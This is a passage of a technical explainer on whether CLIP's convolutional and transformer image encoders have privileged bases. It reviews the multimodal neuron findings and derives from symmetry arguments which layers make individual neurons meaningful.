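# Privileged bases in CLIP image encoders: single neurons in the convolutional and transformer versions

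## What are CLIP's image encoders, and what is a privileged basis?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers). Training adjusts the two encoders so that a picture and a fitting caption have vectors that point in similar directions. The image encoders are also useful without the text encoders, and *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes that many large vision-language models contain one.

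The best-known finding about the inner workings of CLIP's image encoders concerns multimodal neurons, single units that respond to one subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. The encoder in that work was a convolutional network, but OpenAI also trained CLIP with vision transformers as image encoders, and much of the later research is on those. A statement about one neuron in the convolutional encoder may not have a counterpart in the transformer, because only some layers of a network give their coordinate axes a special role. A set of axes with such a role is called a privileged basis.

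### The training objective

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder processes the images, the text encoder processes the texts, and linear projections map both outputs into a shared space, which has 512 dimensions in the version called ViT-B/32. The model then scores every image against every text, producing $N \times N$ scores, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to false ones.

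The score is the cosine similarity. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ it is

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v \rangle}{\|u\| \, \|v\|},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths drop out. The loss then turns each row of the table into a multiple-choice question, namely which of the $N$ texts goes with image $i$:

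$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\text{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The columns cover the reverse task, matching each text to its image, and the full loss averages over both directions. Lowering the loss raises the similarity of true pairs relative to false ones.

This loss depends only on the angles between vectors. Applying the same rotation to all the image and text vectors in the shared space would leave every similarity unchanged. Nothing in the objective, therefore, makes any coordinate of that space special. If individual coordinates matter somewhere in the encoder, the cause must be the layers or the training procedure.

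### One block of each encoder

Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional image encoders, all variants of an older design called the residual network (ResNet), and three vision transformers (ViTs). CLIP-ResNet and CLIP-ViT are short names for the two groups.

A CLIP-ResNet represents an image as a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. A convolution computes a new channel by using a small filter to take a weighted sum of the numbers around each position. The weights are the same everywhere, so a channel that detects vertical edges detects them anywhere in the image. A convolution is usually followed by a ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$, which acts on each number separately and replaces negative values with zero. Leaving normalisation aside, a residual block applies three convolutions with ReLUs between them, adds the result to the block's input (the residual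 addition), and applies another ReLU to the sum.

Bu and Gandelsman (2025) point out in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that this last ReLU prevents us from writing the output of a CLIP-ResNet as a plain sum of each layer's contributions. The exception is the final attention-pooling layer, which treats the grid positions as a sequence, puts their average in front, and uses attention (explained below) to combine them all into one vector for the whole image.

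The vision transformer does not use convolutional layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and map each patch linearly to a vector. In ViT-B/32 the patches are 32 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 49 patches, each mapped to a vector of 768 numbers. A learned vector called the class token is placed at the front of the sequence and gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the network. Learned position vectors mark where each patch came from.

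Twelve identical-looking blocks follow. If $z$ stands for the sequence of vectors, a block computes

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')).$$

LN (layer normalisation) subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The attention layer has 12 heads in this model. For every position, a head computes how much weight to give each position and outputs the weighted average of their linearly transformed vectors. Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between patches. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768.

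Radford and colleagues used this design with small changes, including an extra layer normalisation before the first block. After the last block, the network normalises the class token's vector and projects it into the shared space.

Both designs keep a running sum, called the residual stream, to which each block adds its output. A CLIP-ResNet applies a ReLU to this sum at every block. A CLIP-ViT applies its GELU inside the MLP, before the output is added to the stream, so the sum itself never goes through an activation function.

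### Units, directions and rotations

If a layer had only two coordinates, each image would be a point on a flat sheet, with the first coordinate giving its horizontal position and the second its vertical position. A direction is any arrow from the origin, such as the one halfway between the two axes. An image's position along that arrow is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. A basis is a set of axes sufficient to locate every point, and here two are enough. Rotating the basis turns both axes about the origin by the same angle while the points stay where they are. The distances between images stay the same, but the two numbers that describe each image change. Real layers work the same way with hundreds or thousands of axes.

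In this report, a unit is any single coordinate of any layer, and a neuron is a unit read just after an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU or GELU. The channels of a CLIP-ResNet after a ReLU are therefore neurons, as are the 3,072 hidden units of each MLP in ViT-B/32. The 768 entries of the transformer's residual stream are residual coordinates, not neurons. The literature uses "neuron" more loosely, but this restriction follows *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which reserves the word for the axes of a privileged basis.

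### What makes a basis privileged

Elhage and colleagues explain the idea through word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. If we multiply all the embeddings by a random invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that act on them by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate now has different content. The old coordinates were not special, so it makes no sense to ask what coordinate 17 means, and the basis is called non-privileged.

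If a layer applies an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, rotating its input and then rotating the output back can change the result. Applying ReLU directly to the point $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating the point by 45 degrees first moves it to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The result depends on which axes ReLU acts along, so the way the layer works makes its axes different from other directions. Elhage and colleagues list the neurons of convolutional networks and of transformer MLPs as examples of privileged bases, and word embeddings and the transformer residual stream as examples of non-privileged ones.

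Saying that a layer has a privileged basis can mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim so far is that the architecture treats the axes specially, that is, that the basis is privileged by construction. We can determine whether this is true from a description of the network, without any trained weights.

Another claim is that the axes are special in the trained network, meaning that activations along them look different from activations along randomly rotated axes. This is privilege by training. Only measurement can establish it, and it can occur where the architecture gives no reason to expect it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few dozen residual coordinates in a language model reached values far beyond the rest, although their theory of the architecture implied that no coordinate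 should stand out. They also use "privileged basis" to describe what they measured, whereas the toy-model paper introduces the phrase in terms of the architecture, which is one source of the confusion.

The strongest claim is that each axis stands for one concept. One neuron would detect dogs, another would detect wheels, and a labeled list of neurons would describe the layer. Testing this requires looking at what individual neurons respond to and, preferably, changing their values to see how the output changes. A coordinate with very large values can pass a test for privilege by training without standing for anything a person could name.

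An architecture that privileges a basis encourages training to align concepts with the axes, but does not guarantee it. If evidence for "dog" lies along one axis, a ReLU can remove weak, spurious traces of dog without affecting other concepts, whereas if the evidence does not align with an axis, the ReLU acts on a mixture. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and add that features often fail to align with it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also write that features "can but need not align with neurons". In the terms of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the architecture fixes the axes and training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not match.

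Without privilege by construction, alignment is still possible, but one would need some other explanation for it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires that the neuron be strongly active for both concepts and that changing its value also change the model's behaviour on both. By that standard, a gallery of images that activate the neuron suggests polysemanticity but doesn't prove it.

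According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Mu and Andreas (2020) found that some neurons in vision models respond to related concepts, some to simple logical combinations of concepts, and a substantial fraction to things with no apparent connection. Only the last group is polysemantic in the sense used here.

A neuron can be polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions for each concept to have its own. On the sheet of paper, "cat" could point up and to the right, halfway between the two axes, and "car" could point down and to the right at the same angle. These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, but both raise the horizontal coordinate, so the neuron it represents responds to both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own axis.

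Superposition is a different situation, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. ("Feature" here means roughly a property of the input that the network represents.) No rotation can then give every feature its own axis. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network that squeezes five features $x$ through two dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

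The loss weighted some of the five features more heavily than others. When features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, each of its neighbours appears to be active at about 0.31 of that feature's strength. The network can tolerate this interference because sparse features seldom occur together and because the ReLU at the output, with a suitable bias, filters out small values. Larger spaces can fit more features per dimension this way, because the number of directions at almost right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number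 of dimensions $n$, while only $n$ directions can be at exact right angles.

The two-dimensional layer $h$ in this experiment has no nonlinearity of its own. The output depends on $W$ only through $W^{\top}W$, which doesn't change when $W$ is rotated, so the pentagon can have any orientation. Superposition therefore doesn't require neurons or a privileged basis, and it can occur in a transformer's residual stream as well as in an MLP.

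Superposition is a popular explanation for the polysemantic neurons found in real networks. In the toy network, five features clearly cannot each have their own axis, because there are only two axes. For real networks, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for all the features. Bereska and Gavves mention noise during training, which may encourage a network to spread one feature over several neurons. A count of polysemantic neurons in a CLIP encoder therefore describes how its features line up with its axes, and it takes further evidence to show that those neurons are polysemantic because the encoder has more features than neurons.

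### Which units to compare

Whether a finding about a ResNet neuron holds in a ViT depends on which ViT units it is compared with. Suppose a channel in the last block of a CLIP-ResNet responds to lighthouses, and someone wants to know whether ViT-B/32 has a lighthouse neuron too. The ResNet channel is both a coordinate of the residual stream and, because a ReLU follows the addition, a neuron. In the transformer, residual coordinates and neurons are separate units. One could search the 768 residual coordinates, which match the channel's place on the main path to the output, or the 3,072 neurons in each of the 12 MLPs, whose activations, like the channel's, have passed through an elementwise nonlinearity. If no residual coordinate responds to lighthouses, that is weak evidence that the finding fails to carry over, since there is no architectural reason to expect the lighthouse direction to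 lie along one of those axes. If no MLP neuron responds to them, that is stronger evidence.

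## What did the multimodal neuron study examine?

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found multimodal neurons in the last block of a CLIP-ResNet. Their evidence comes from one layer of one kind of encoder, so the details of that layer matter for any comparison with a CLIP-ViT.

### The encoder and the layer

Goh and colleagues examined four CLIP models of different sizes and found multimodal neurons in all of them. They did most of their detailed work on RN50x4, a convolutional encoder that uses about four times the compute of a ResNet-50. They describe CLIP's image side simply as a ResNet. The study includes none of the vision transformers that Radford and colleagues trained. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), a later search for such neurons in a language model, calls RN50x4 "ResNet-50", after its base design.

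The layer is the last one before attention pooling and has 2,560 channels in RN50x4. Bocini (2025), whose master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* retested ten of these neurons, reports that each channel has a 9 by 9 grid of values for an image 288 pixels wide, and that the pooling layer turns all the grids into one vector of 640 numbers.

Goh and colleagues call the layer the final convolutional layer, which leaves unclear whether the activations come from before or after the block's last ReLU. Their detailed plots extend well below zero, and they describe negative values as pre-ReLU activations, so these plots must show the sum that goes into the ReLU. Bocini reads the same channels after the ReLU, so the two readings differ only where the sum is negative.

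### The comparison with the human brain

The word "multimodal" comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported single neurons in the human brain that each responded to one person in several forms. The most famous one responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the CLIP work, places these cells in the medial temporal lobe, where electrodes in epilepsy patients had recorded their activity.

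Goh and colleagues compare the Halle Berry cell with neuron 244 of RN50x4. This neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". They contrast it with a neuron from an older image classifier, InceptionV1. That neuron responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text. "Text" here means letters in a picture, since the image encoder takes only images as input.

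The comparison between brain and network rests on example images rather than a common measurement, and Goh and colleagues make it cautiously. A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical cell that responds very specifically to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. The researchers don't think the term fits CLIP's neurons, because these also respond, though more weakly, to associated subjects. A Barack Obama neuron, for instance, responds to Michelle Obama. They prefer to think of the neurons as visual topic features, units that respond to a cluster of related things. The 2005 recordings remain controversial within neuroscience, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

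### How they worked out what a neuron responds to

Dataset examples are the images in a large collection that give a neuron its highest activations. Feature visualisation creates an image by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Goh and colleagues also rendered English words as pictures and ranked the words by how strongly they activated each neuron.

Ordinary feature visualisation works badly on a neuron with several facets, that is, one that responds to several distinct kinds of image. The optimisation tends either to mix the facets into nonsense or to show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore introduced faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a theme such as faces, text or architecture. They first train a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to tell images of the theme from ordinary images, using the activations $g(x)$ of a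 lower layer. If $f$ is the rest of the computation, from that layer up to the neuron, they then look for the image $x$ that maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, the gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much a small increase in each lower unit would raise the neuron's activation, and $\odot$ multiplies it by that unit's current activation. The product estimates how much each lower unit contributes to the neuron, and $w$ gives more weight to contributions from units typical of the theme. Rewarding $w^{\top}g(x)$ alone would also favour theme-like content unrelated to the neuron, and it gave much worse images.

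Both kinds of visualisation show what drives a neuron to extreme activations, but the neuron may behave differently on most images. Goh and colleagues therefore divided each neuron's activations into equal intervals, from the most negative to the most positive, and sampled a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations, though they had chosen the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind. The results were plotted as the probability of each category at a given activation, measured in standard deviations from zero.

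The plot changed the interpretation of one neuron, which Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron although it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations were mostly for flags, country names and similar national symbols. Its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly had to do with the ethnicity of the people in the picture, a pattern that the top dataset examples alone would not have shown.

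### The Donald Trump neuron

The best-documented case is neuron 89 of RN50x4. It responds strongly to pictures of Donald Trump in many settings, including effigies and caricatures in various artistic media, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The team labeled about 650 images to plot the neuron's activations. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump, counting photographs, art and writing together.

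They also searched the web for pictures of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", which keeps the setting roughly the same, and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. The median was highest for Trump. Pictures of his colleagues, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron more weakly.

The 90% figure is the share of very high activations that come from images related to Trump. Goh and colleagues warn that their plots measure this precision and not recall, which would be the share of Trump pictures that produce a high activation. Suppose, hypothetically, that one image in 10,000 shows Trump and that half of those barely activate the neuron. The missed pictures would make up about 0.005% of the images with low activations, so a sample of a few hundred would be very unlikely to include any.

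Bocini's later measurements support the claim that neuron 89 is selective for Trump. Its activations after the ReLU separated Trump images from others almost perfectly, with means more than eight standard deviations apart. This isn't surprising, since Bocini picked all ten neurons for high selectivity. He then used an optimisation method called DeepDream to create images that maximise the neuron's activation. These reached higher activations than any natural image in the test, but none of the human participants recognised Trump in them. Very high activations therefore indicate Trump for images like those in the dataset, but not for every image.

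### People, regions and emotions

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons they found into families, including brands, art styles, holidays, religions and counting, and examined three families closely.

Person neurons respond to public figures and fictional characters, but most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. The encoder represents them with combinations of neurons. For example, the combination for Mike Pence includes the Trump neuron. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model the team examined.

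Region neurons respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and local faces, and many respond to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. When the team ranked rendered words by how strongly they activated each neuron in RN50x4, the top five words were all geographic for 64 neurons (2.5%). Including less explicit associations, such as "hockey" for Canada, they estimated that about 4% of the neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

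Emotion neurons number in the dozens and respond to faces, body language, drawings and words. To find out how they combine, Goh and colleagues simplified the attention pooling until CLIP's score for an image and a text had the form

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\| \, \|x_{\text{text}}\|},$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the neurons' activations and $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text vector. For a fixed text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight per neuron. The weights for "jealous" reduced to a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and those for "bored" to relaxed plus grumpy, after a sparse regression and some cleaning by hand. The team then took the top neuron for each emotion word, raised its activation artificially on a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the word went up. This is stronger evidence than a gallery of images,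 because it shows that the neuron affects the output.

The families vary between models. Every model had an Australia neuron, but only some had one for the UK. In the models without a UK neuron, a Europe neuron seemed to cover the UK as well. Even four convolutional encoders with the same training objective differ in which concepts get a neuron, so if a CLIP-ViT lacked a UK neuron, the difference in architecture would not necessarily be the reason.

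CLIP seems to represent some knowledge without a dedicated neuron. According to OpenAI's summary, CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, yet the team found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information lies along some other direction in the model's activations or in a more complex shape.

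### Did the study test the axes?

Goh and colleagues judged a sample of 50 neurons from the final layer and rated 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% is 64% to 88%. Most neurons in this layer therefore made sense to the people who examined them, but this doesn't show that the neurons' axes are special. Testing that would require judging 50 random directions in the same layer by the same procedure, preferably without telling the judges which were neurons.

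Goh and colleagues report no such count and no test on rotated axes. They say that neurons seemed more interpretable to them than random directions, but describe this as their "qualitative experience". They may well be right, but people readily find a theme in a set of similar pictures, so without a comparison we can't tell how much of the 76% comes from the axes.

A classification experiment comes closer to testing whether training aligned useful concepts with individual neurons. The team trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and forced most of its weights to zero, so that each class used only three neurons on average. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. A classifier that can use every neuron can do equally well after any rotation of the axes, because its weights can rotate with them. A classifier limited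 to so few neurons per class generally can't adjust this way, so its accuracy depends on the axes. The study lacks a comparison with the same classifier on rotated axes. Much lower accuracy there would be good evidence that training had produced the alignment.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs, drawings and words, which Goh and colleagues count as facets of one subject. Bu and Gandelsman later found that a neuron's facets can separate downstream of the neuron. In the larger RN50x16, neuron 624 responds to butterflies, but its contribution through one attention head is largest for butterflies on clothing.

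Goh and colleagues relied on feature visualisation to identify polysemantic neurons. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Its visualisations include a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the metal and corners of a car, so the team concluded that it responds to each separately rather than to something they share, such as the round shape of eyes and headlights.

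CLIP also has cases in between, which Goh and colleagues call conjoined neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The words look alike, but the neuron also responds to the places themselves. Goh and colleagues suggest that such a neuron may be left over from early in training, when the encoder could not yet tell the words apart, or that the encoder may still have trouble doing so in some cases, such as large lettering. Superposition might also favour packing the concepts together, and they had not ruled out coincidence.

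The residual addition can also combine concepts in one neuron. It adds channel 34 of the last convolution to channel 34 of the stream, for example, whatever the two contain. Hough, Liu and Ryan, in *CLIP enrichment circuits*, traced this in the smaller CLIP-RN50, where they also found Trump, Buddha and hat neurons. Unit 34 of its last layer seems to combine the written word "you", which arrives through the stream, with bloody wounds, which the convolution adds. But on the unit's feature visualisation, the stream supplied 99.66% of the activation, so the wounds contribute little at best. Similarly, for about 86% of channels, the stream supplied more than 90% of the input to the last ReLU. Hough and colleagues concluded that such combinations are exceptions.

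### Negative activations

Goh and colleagues report that the neurons' negative values were often interpretable too, though they don't quantify how often. For the mental illness neuron, which responds to words such as "depression" and "anxiety", the images with the most negative values showed exercise, sports and music events. For the Trump neuron, they included the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite and civil rights activists. Only four images in the Trump neuron's labeled set related to black or gay rights, so the team collected ten more for each subject from a web search. These reliably gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The follow-up was small, but it tested the pattern on new images.

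What this means for the neuron depends on what happens at the last ReLU. At one position in the grid, let $s$ be a channel's value in the stream and $c$ the value that the last convolution adds. The neuron's activation is

$$a = \max(0, z), \qquad z = s + c.$$

The stream value $s$ is the output of a ReLU, so it cannot be negative. This means $z$ is negative only when the convolution subtracts more than $s$. The attention pooling receives only $a$, so $z$ values of −0.1 and −6 have the same effect on the output. If CLIP uses the presence of a rainbow flag in an image, that information must reach the output through other neurons.

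The post-ReLU activation is all we need from a neuron to predict what the rest of the encoder does, but it doesn't explain how the neuron arrives at that value. If $s = 6$ and $c = -4$, the activation is 2, but a list of the neuron's top images doesn't show that something in the picture has cut the activation by two thirds. The negative side of the pre-ReLU plot can suggest what reduced it.

It is a little odd that the neuron's negative values make sense, because the ReLU replaces them with zero and so gives training no direct reason to organise them. One plausible explanation is that training lowers the neuron's value for images that would otherwise activate it by mistake. The weights that do this also push the value further below zero for images that were never close to activating it.

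## Which layers privilege their neurons by construction?

The last ReLU in a CLIP-ResNet acts on each channel separately, which makes the channel axes different from every other direction in the layer. Similar operations occur at many places in both encoders, but not everywhere, and we can find them from the equations alone. If we can rotate a layer's activations and adjust the weights on either side so that the network still computes the same function, then the layer's coordinates are arbitrary and the architecture doesn't privilege them.

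### The symmetry argument

Suppose one layer computes a vector $h = Wx$ and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $V$, with no nonlinearity in between. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, which means that $Q^{\top}Q = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing. (Reflections satisfy this equation too, and "rotation" covers both from here on.) If we replace $W$ by $QW$ and $V$ by $VQ^{\top}$, then

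$$(VQ^{\top})(QW)x = VWx.$$

The middle vector is now $Qh$, so each of its coordinates has different content than before, but the output for every input is unchanged.

For example, let $h = (3, -1)$, and let the next layer compute a weighted sum of the two coordinates with weights $(1, 2)$. The result is $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot (-1) = 1$. The matrix for a rotation by 45 degrees is

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

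It moves $h$ to $(4/\sqrt{2},\, 2/\sqrt{2})$, or about $(2.83, 1.41)$, and the weights to $(-1/\sqrt{2},\, 3/\sqrt{2})$, or about $(-0.71, 2.12)$. The new weighted sum is $-2 + 3 = 1$, as before.

With a ReLU between the two layers, rotating the activations can change the network's output. Applied directly to $(3, -1)$, the ReLU gives $(3, 0)$. If we rotate first, we get $(2.83, 1.41)$. Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives $(3, -1)$. With the weights $(1, 2)$, the output is 3 in the original network and 1 in the rotated one.

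Rotating back is only one way to compensate, and perhaps a different matrix $B$ after the ReLU would work. It would have to satisfy $B\,\text{ReLU}(Qx) = \text{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are enough to determine it:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{2} & 0 \\ -\sqrt{2} & \sqrt{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x = (3, -1)$, however, this matrix produces $(4, -2)$ instead of the correct $(3, 0)$. No matrix can undo the rotation for all inputs.

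### How much freedom an elementwise nonlinearity leaves

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the general case. Let $\varphi$ be a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. They looked for every invertible matrix $A$ before $\varphi$ that some matrix $B$ can match afterwards, so that for all $x$

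$$\varphi(Ax) = B\,\varphi(x).$$

Differentiating the $i$-th coordinate of both sides with respect to $x_j$ gives

$$\varphi'\big((Ax)_i\big)\,A_{ij} = B_{ij}\,\varphi'(x_j).$$

Suppose that row $i$ of $A$ mixes two coordinates, so that $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ik}$ are both nonzero. If we fix $x_j$ at a value where the slope $\varphi'(x_j)$ isn't zero and vary $x_k$, the right side stays constant, but the left side changes because the slope of a nonlinear function isn't the same everywhere. This contradiction means each row of $A$ has exactly one nonzero entry, so $A$ can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a number.

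The possible scaling factors depend on the activation function. ReLU allows any positive factor. For example, $\text{ReLU}(2x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, so the next layer can halve its weight to compensate. For GELU, Godfrey and colleagues found that neurons can only be reordered. The same is true of the close approximation of GELU that CLIP's transformers use, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.702x)$, where the sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by about 2.29, while doubling it from 10 to 20 multiplies the output by 2.00, so no single factor in the next layer can compensate.

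Conversely, we can recover the coordinate axes from the changes ReLU permits alone, because any finite set of directions that all these changes preserve must lie along those axes. This gives "privileged by construction" an exact meaning for a ReLU layer.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer convolutional network trained to sort small images into ten classes. They multiplied the weights before one ReLU by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network lost significantly less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled channels than when it was a random rotation. Retraining let the later layers learn any weights that could compensate for the matrix, so the result fits the theorem that no such weights exist for a rotation.

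The theorem covers all possible inputs, but if two channels in a real network never went below zero, the ReLU would never change them, and rotating them into each other by a small enough angle would do no harm. This isn't typical of the layer with the multimodal neurons, where Goh and colleagues often saw values well below zero before the last ReLU.

### The convolutional encoder

A typical block in a CLIP-ResNet computes

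$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(F(x) + x\big),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream coming in and $F$ consists of three convolutions. Each convolution has a batch normalisation after it, which shifts and rescales every channel using statistics from the training data. After training, these shifts and scales are fixed numbers, so we can fold them into the convolution and ignore them. The ReLUs between the convolutions privilege the channels inside the block.

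The ReLU outside the brackets applies to the sum, so it privileges the axes of the residual stream as well. The copy of CLIP in Towhee, an open-source software library, also adds the old stream to the new output and then applies the ReLU. This order is usual for ResNets. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write that ResNets differ from transformers, whose streams are purely additive, because they have nonlinearities on the stream or wherever a layer takes input from it.

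The freedom that remains is a matrix $A$ that reorders the channels and multiplies them by positive factors. Suppose the incoming stream is $Ax$ instead of $x$. The first convolution can absorb $A^{-1}$, and the last one can absorb $A$, so the block computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(A\,F(x) + Ax\big) = A\,\text{ReLU}\big(F(x) + x\big).$$

The next block must therefore receive a stream with the same change $A$, because the stream enters the sum without passing through any weights, and nothing on that path could convert one order of channels into another. Godfrey and colleagues state the same restriction for any layers joined by a sequence of residual connections.

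A CLIP-ResNet has four stages with increasing numbers of channels (320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560 in RN50x4). At the start of each stage, the stream passes through a 1×1 convolution, whose weights can change the order of the channels. Each stage therefore has its own $A$, which all of its blocks share. The channels inside each block can have their own order.

The number in "neuron 89" is therefore arbitrary, but it refers to the same axis throughout the last stage. The size of a neuron's activation is also arbitrary, since we could double it and halve the weights that use it. Goh and colleagues measured activations in standard deviations, which removes the dependence on scale. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This reduces the scaling symmetry, as Godfrey and colleagues note, but doesn't restore any freedom to rotate.

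Two networks with the same design need not order their channels the same way, but reordering and rescaling the channels might be enough to match them. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one small convolutional network to the later layers of another trained from different random starting weights. When the joining layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. With an unrestricted linear joining layer, accuracy was almost the same as in the original networks. So reordering and rescaling account for much of the difference between two trained networks, but some of it involves mixing channels. This agrees with Goh and colleagues' finding that different CLIP-ResNets have neurons for different concepts.

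The attention pooling layer follows the last ReLU. It averages the grid positions, adds position vectors and multiplies by several matrices. None of these steps depends on the axes, so the pooling would work equally well with a rotated version of its input. The neurons in front of the pooling layer are privileged because of the ReLUs before it.

### Rotating the stream of the transformer

In a CLIP-ViT, the attention layer and the MLP add their outputs straight into the stream, with no nonlinearity afterwards. To see what a rotation does, it helps to start with something simpler than layer normalisation, an operation that only sets the length of the vector:

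$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|},$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates, 768 in ViT-B/32. A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so $\text{RMSNorm}(Qz) = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(z)$. With this normalisation, the MLP adds the following vector to the stream:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\varphi\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\text{RMSNorm}(z) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose the stream now contains $Qz$ instead of $z$. We replace the matrix that reads from the stream by $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$, the matrix that writes to it by $QW_{\text{out}}$, and the output bias by $Qb_{\text{out}}$. The input to $\varphi$ is then

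$$W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}\,\text{RMSNorm}(Qz) + b_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}\,Q^{\top}Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(z) + b_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}\,\text{RMSNorm}(z) + b_{\text{in}},$$

exactly as before. The nonlinearity therefore produces the same numbers, and the new output matrix and bias turn them into $Qm$. The sum in the stream is $Qz + Qm = Q(z + m)$, which is the old sum after the same rotation. The attention layer works the same way, since it reads from the stream through the matrices for queries, keys and values and writes to it through an output matrix. We can then repeat the step for every block.

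The rotation has to be applied at the network's input and undone at its output. In *GLF-Q* (2026), a method for storing the numbers in vision transformers with fewer bits, the patch embedding, the class token and the position vectors absorb $Q$, and the final layer absorbs its inverse. CLIP needs one more change at the input because of its extra normalisation there.

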